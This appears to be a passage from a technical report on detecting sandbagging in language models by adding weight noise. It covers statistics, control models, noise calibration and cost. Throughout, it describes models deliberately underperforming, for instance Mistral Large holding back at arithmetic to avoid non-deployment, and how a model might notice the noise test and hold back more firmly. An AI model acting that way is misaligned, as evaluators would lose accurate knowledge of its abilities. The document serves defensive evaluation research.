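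| 30 | 1.36 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 300 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 1.20 |

Luck inflates low scores most, and evaluators have most reason to check low scores. Adding questions reduces this inflation much more than running fewer noised models does, because the best of even 100 independent scores is still 2.5 standard errors above the mean.

Real scores are correlated because all the noised models answer the same questions and weak noise leaves most answers unchanged, so the inflation is smaller. Suppose 18 of the 30 questions are so easy that the model always gets them right, eight are so hard that it always gets them wrong, and it has a 50% chance on each of the other four. The average score is still 20, but no noised model can exceed 22, so φ cannot exceed 1.10. Strongly noised models also produce few lucky scores, because the noise has ruined them.

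The correlation helps more for some models and tasks than for others. Dufour and colleagues made copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, each with noise added to one output matrix, and the copies' scores on 200 practice questions had a standard deviation of two to three points. Independent scores at that accuracy would have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so much of the chance variation remained.

The unaltered model's score can also be low by chance. If the model happens to miss most of the questions on which it is nearly undecided between a right and a wrong answer, almost any small disturbance will raise its score. This is a particular risk when testers run the sweep because a score looked surprisingly low.

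### Confirming the best setting on new questions

Testers should choose the noise on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. In the Countdown experiments of Dufour and colleagues, the best noised copy gained 11 points on the questions used to choose it and only 2.4 on new ones. Selection barely improved scores on new questions, where the copies selected as best averaged 69.7% and randomly chosen copies 69.4%.

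Few of the noised models that Gröger and colleagues selected on GSM8K passed a retest on new questions either. The researchers chose the models using only 32 questions, then checked for a gain of at least ten percentage points on 64 others.

The evaluator should keep the exact noise pattern from the first set, not just its strength. Noise may disrupt the underperformance in only one draw out of six, so a fresh draw at the same σ would often fail to reproduce a real effect. Fresh draws are useful afterwards to estimate how often noise of that strength works.

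The evaluator must also rescore the original model on the new questions and compare the two models question by question. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* offers a suitable standard. To prove that a model was sandbagging, the red team had to show that the model scored significantly higher with the password on 100 questions, using McNemar's test. This test counts only the questions that exactly one version answers correctly. If noise corrects 14 answers and spoils 4, the score rises by ten points, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 3% of the time. If noise corrects 25 and spoils 15, the gain is the same, but the probability of such an imbalance by chance is about 15%.

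An evaluator who runs confirmation tests on 20 settings at a 5% threshold should expect about one false success. A stricter threshold or a third set of questions would guard against this.

### Honest and sandbagging models of the same architecture

Confirmation removes gains due to chance, but not real gains in honest models, such as those from better formatting or a better stopping point. To measure how large these real gains can be, the evaluator needs honest models with the same architecture and number of passes as the suspect model.

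Honest control models should have unaltered scores about as low as the suspect's. In the Mistral Large experiment, the prompt included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. In the control, the note gave the same consequence for doing too badly. This is a good design because the model and almost all of the prompt stay the same. Tice and colleagues report ratios of 1.515 with the first note and 1.075 with the second. But a rise from 93% to 100% gives a ratio of 1.075, so the control may have had no room to improve further. An honest model that starts at 67%, because its questions are harder or it has had less training, would be a fairer comparison.

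Sandbagging controls show whether the test misses real sandbagging. For a suspect version of Ouro, the evaluator could password-lock another copy and check that noise raises its score. More than one such control is needed because noise exposes prompted sandbagging much better than most trained sandbagging. The set should include a model that imitates a weaker one. For adaptive depth, it should also include a model that underperforms by stopping early, which the fixed-depth comparison can expose. Password-locking can itself change how a model responds to noise, so the honest controls should receive the same amount of training on ordinary answers.

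No single threshold would clear the honest models tested by Tice and colleagues and also catch the trained sandbaggers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The honest models had average ratios of up to 1.143, while the sandbaggers averaged 1.094 on the tasks they were sandbagging. These results count against Tice and colleagues' argument that sandbagging produces such distinctive gains that testers do not need honest models for comparison.

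The evaluator can instead set a threshold from the honest controls. If the evaluator runs 20 comparable honest sweeps and flags a suspect only when its ratio exceeds all of them, an honest suspect has a 1 in 21 chance of being flagged. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but only if the suspect's sweep resembles the other 20 in everything except sandbagging.

### Noise matched by its effect

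A σ that is harmless to one model can severely impair another. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation LawZero measured this for noise in activations. They added noise to every layer's activations while a model read a sentence. They found the highest noise level at which the model showed no sign of noticing the noise, and the highest at which it still answered at least 95% of easy comprehension questions correctly.

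| Model | No sign of noticing up to σ = | Easy questions still right up to σ = |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Noise with σ = 0.01 is too strong for Mistral-Small-24B and too weak for Qwen3-32B, so comparing the two models at the same σ would mostly measure their general sensitivity to noise. Weight noise could cause the same problem in comparisons of looped and ordinary models.

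The tester can match weight noise by its effect, running each model on neutral text and recording how often the noise changes the most likely next token. The tester then finds the noise level σ that changes, for example, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in each model, and compares the models at these matched levels. The text should be unrelated to the suspected task, because changed answers on that task may be the effect the tester wants to measure. Gröger and colleagues matched noise by how far it moved the models' internal states. For looped models, outputs seem the better measure, since a loop can end in a different state and still give the same answer.

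The tester should still report σ, because a sweep matched only by effect cannot show whether looping made the model more fragile.

The value of σ at which a gain appears can also help identify its cause. Dufour and colleagues tested how well their first-order approximation predicts which tokens change in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The approximation predicted 97.5% of the changes correctly at σ = 0.00025, 90% at 0.001 and only 25% at 0.006. A gain at the weakest noise levels may therefore come from small shifts in the model's preferences between tokens. The tester can check this by adding random numbers to the logits and leaving the weights unchanged. If the score rises just as much, the gain can occur without disrupting the model's internal computation. The model could still be sandbagging, because crude sandbagging, such as skipping the working, may also disappear when token preferences shift.

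### Separate noise for looped and unlooped parts

If the tester sweeps noise separately over the looped core, the adapter and the layers that run once, damage to one fragile part won't mask the effects of noise on the others. In Huginn, for example, adding noise to all parts together could damage the sensitive adapter enough to ruin the model's ability before the core receives enough noise to disrupt any sandbagging there. The tester should choose noise strengths that affect each part to a similar degree, since a part that runs 32 times needs less noise than one that runs once.

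A gain from adding noise to the loop does not show that the loop contains the sandbagging. Dufour and colleagues disturbed one block at a time in OLMo, an honest model. Disturbing any single block produced much of the gain in their selection-and-voting experiment, and the later blocks gave the largest gains. The tester needs to run the same sweeps on an honest looped model to know which pattern is normal.

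### Unrelated tasks and guessing as reference points

A tester who suspects a model of sandbagging on dangerous chemistry can run the same sweep on harmless chemistry or history questions of similar difficulty and format. If scores rise equally on the dangerous and harmless questions, that suggests a general problem, such as a poor prompt or a badly set exit gate.

Noise that helps only with dangerous chemistry has not necessarily disrupted sandbagging. When Gan and Isola compared noised copies of honest models on seven tasks, the copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others, and this specialisation increased with model size. The tester should therefore find the best noise pattern separately for each task and compare the confirmed gains. If the tester only tried the chemistry pattern on history, almost any honest gain in chemistry would look suspiciously specific.

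Unrelated tasks also fail as a reference if the model sandbags on everything. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, so its reference scores might have risen along with its other scores.

A rise in score after adding noise counts as recovered ability only if the new score exceeds the scores from both random guessing and always giving the single best answer. When Dufour and colleagues combined the best noised copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the score for classifying chemical reactions rose from 6.3% to 31.9%, but a program that always names the most common class also scores 31.9%.

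### Could a model notice the test?

All eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could locate noise in their own activations. Each model read two sentences, with noise added to its activations for one of them, and had to pick that sentence. With strong enough noise, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. The models still answered ordinary questions about the two sentences correctly, so they were not simply favouring the disturbed one.

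The models were also shown a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the useful noise range, most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered yes, although it was good at picking which of two sentences had been disturbed, so a denial is weak evidence that a model did not detect the disturbance.

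The study did not test weight noise, sandbagging or looped models. It disturbed only one sentence and left the rest of the prompt clean, which gave the model something to compare. Weight noise affects every token, including the question about the noise, so it may be harder to recognise. But the models could detect noise too weak to stop them from answering easy questions. A weight-noise test needs noise in a similar range, strong enough to disrupt sandbagging but weak enough to preserve ability.

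A model that detected the test could hold back more firmly, and the test would miss the sandbagging. It could also infer from the noise that it was in training and do its best to avoid being changed. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this second possibility mainly for dropout, which some developers use in training. The score would then rise and reveal the ability, even though the noise had not disrupted anything in the model.

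A sandbagging model's score could rise under weight noise because the model recognises the noise or because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. To help distinguish these explanations, a tester could process one sentence with noised weights and another with the original weights, save the activations from both, and test whether the original model can use them to identify the noised sentence. If the score rises at noise levels too weak for the model to do this, recognition is an unlikely explanation. In a looped model, repeated passes might make the disturbance easier to recognise or might erase it, and nobody has measured which.

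### What each outcome would justify

If a rise above the honest controls and above guessing is confirmed, the developer should plan for at least the higher score and try stronger methods, such as fine-tuning, but the rise does not establish intent. Mistral Large's written reasoning gave some evidence of intent. For one wrong answer, the model wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment, while the two noised versions that got everything right did not mention the incentive. A latent-reasoning model could make the same decision without writing it down.

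The tester can still change the incentive, as Tice and colleagues did, and see whether the unaltered model's score changes. The rest of the prompt must stay the same. In their experiment, removing a short phrase about monitoring restored Mistral Large's full performance.

**A negative result** means the score falls as noise increases, at about the same rate as in the honest controls. How reassuring this is depends on how often the test catches known sandbaggers. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest models.

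| Share of sandbagging controls caught | Probability of sandbagging after a rise | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

These rates are made up, but the second row is probably closer to what noise has achieved on most trained sandbaggers. At those rates, a negative result barely changes the evaluator's opinion.

**A flat result**, in which the score hardly changes, supports the weakest conclusions. If the model's predictions on neutral text have not changed either, the noise was too weak and the sweep should continue. If those predictions have become worse, the model may have been guessing from the start, so that noise could not lower its score, or its underperformance may be very robust to noise.

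### Access and computing cost

Tice and colleagues describe their method as grey-box, meaning the tester can change the weights without seeing their values. A developer could therefore let outsiders choose the noise seeds and strengths, and send back only the model's answers. For a looped model, the tester also needs to choose which parts receive noise, set the number of passes and record when the exit gate stops the loop. Outsiders can already do all this with open-weight models.

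The cost is modest when models give short multiple-choice answers. Tice and colleagues needed about 500 minutes on one A100 GPU for each pairing of model and benchmark, or about $25 at the $3 an hour they paid. At that rate, twenty honest sweeps, three sandbagging controls and the suspect model would cost about $600, and testing noise separately in the looped and unlooped parts would double that. Written maths answers took about five times as long. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times, which takes roughly four times the computation of a single pass. Training the control models and repeating runs with different sampling seeds would cost extra.

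Large models and long tasks are the main obstacle. The Mistral Large experiment occupied eight A100s for 24 hours with only 30 questions, and the researchers left out error bars because more seeds would have required too much computation. An evaluator could instead use ten noise strengths matched by effect, with 20 seeds at each, which takes 200 runs rather than 505. Using 20 seeds at each strength also gives more chances to detect underperformance that noise disrupts only occasionally.
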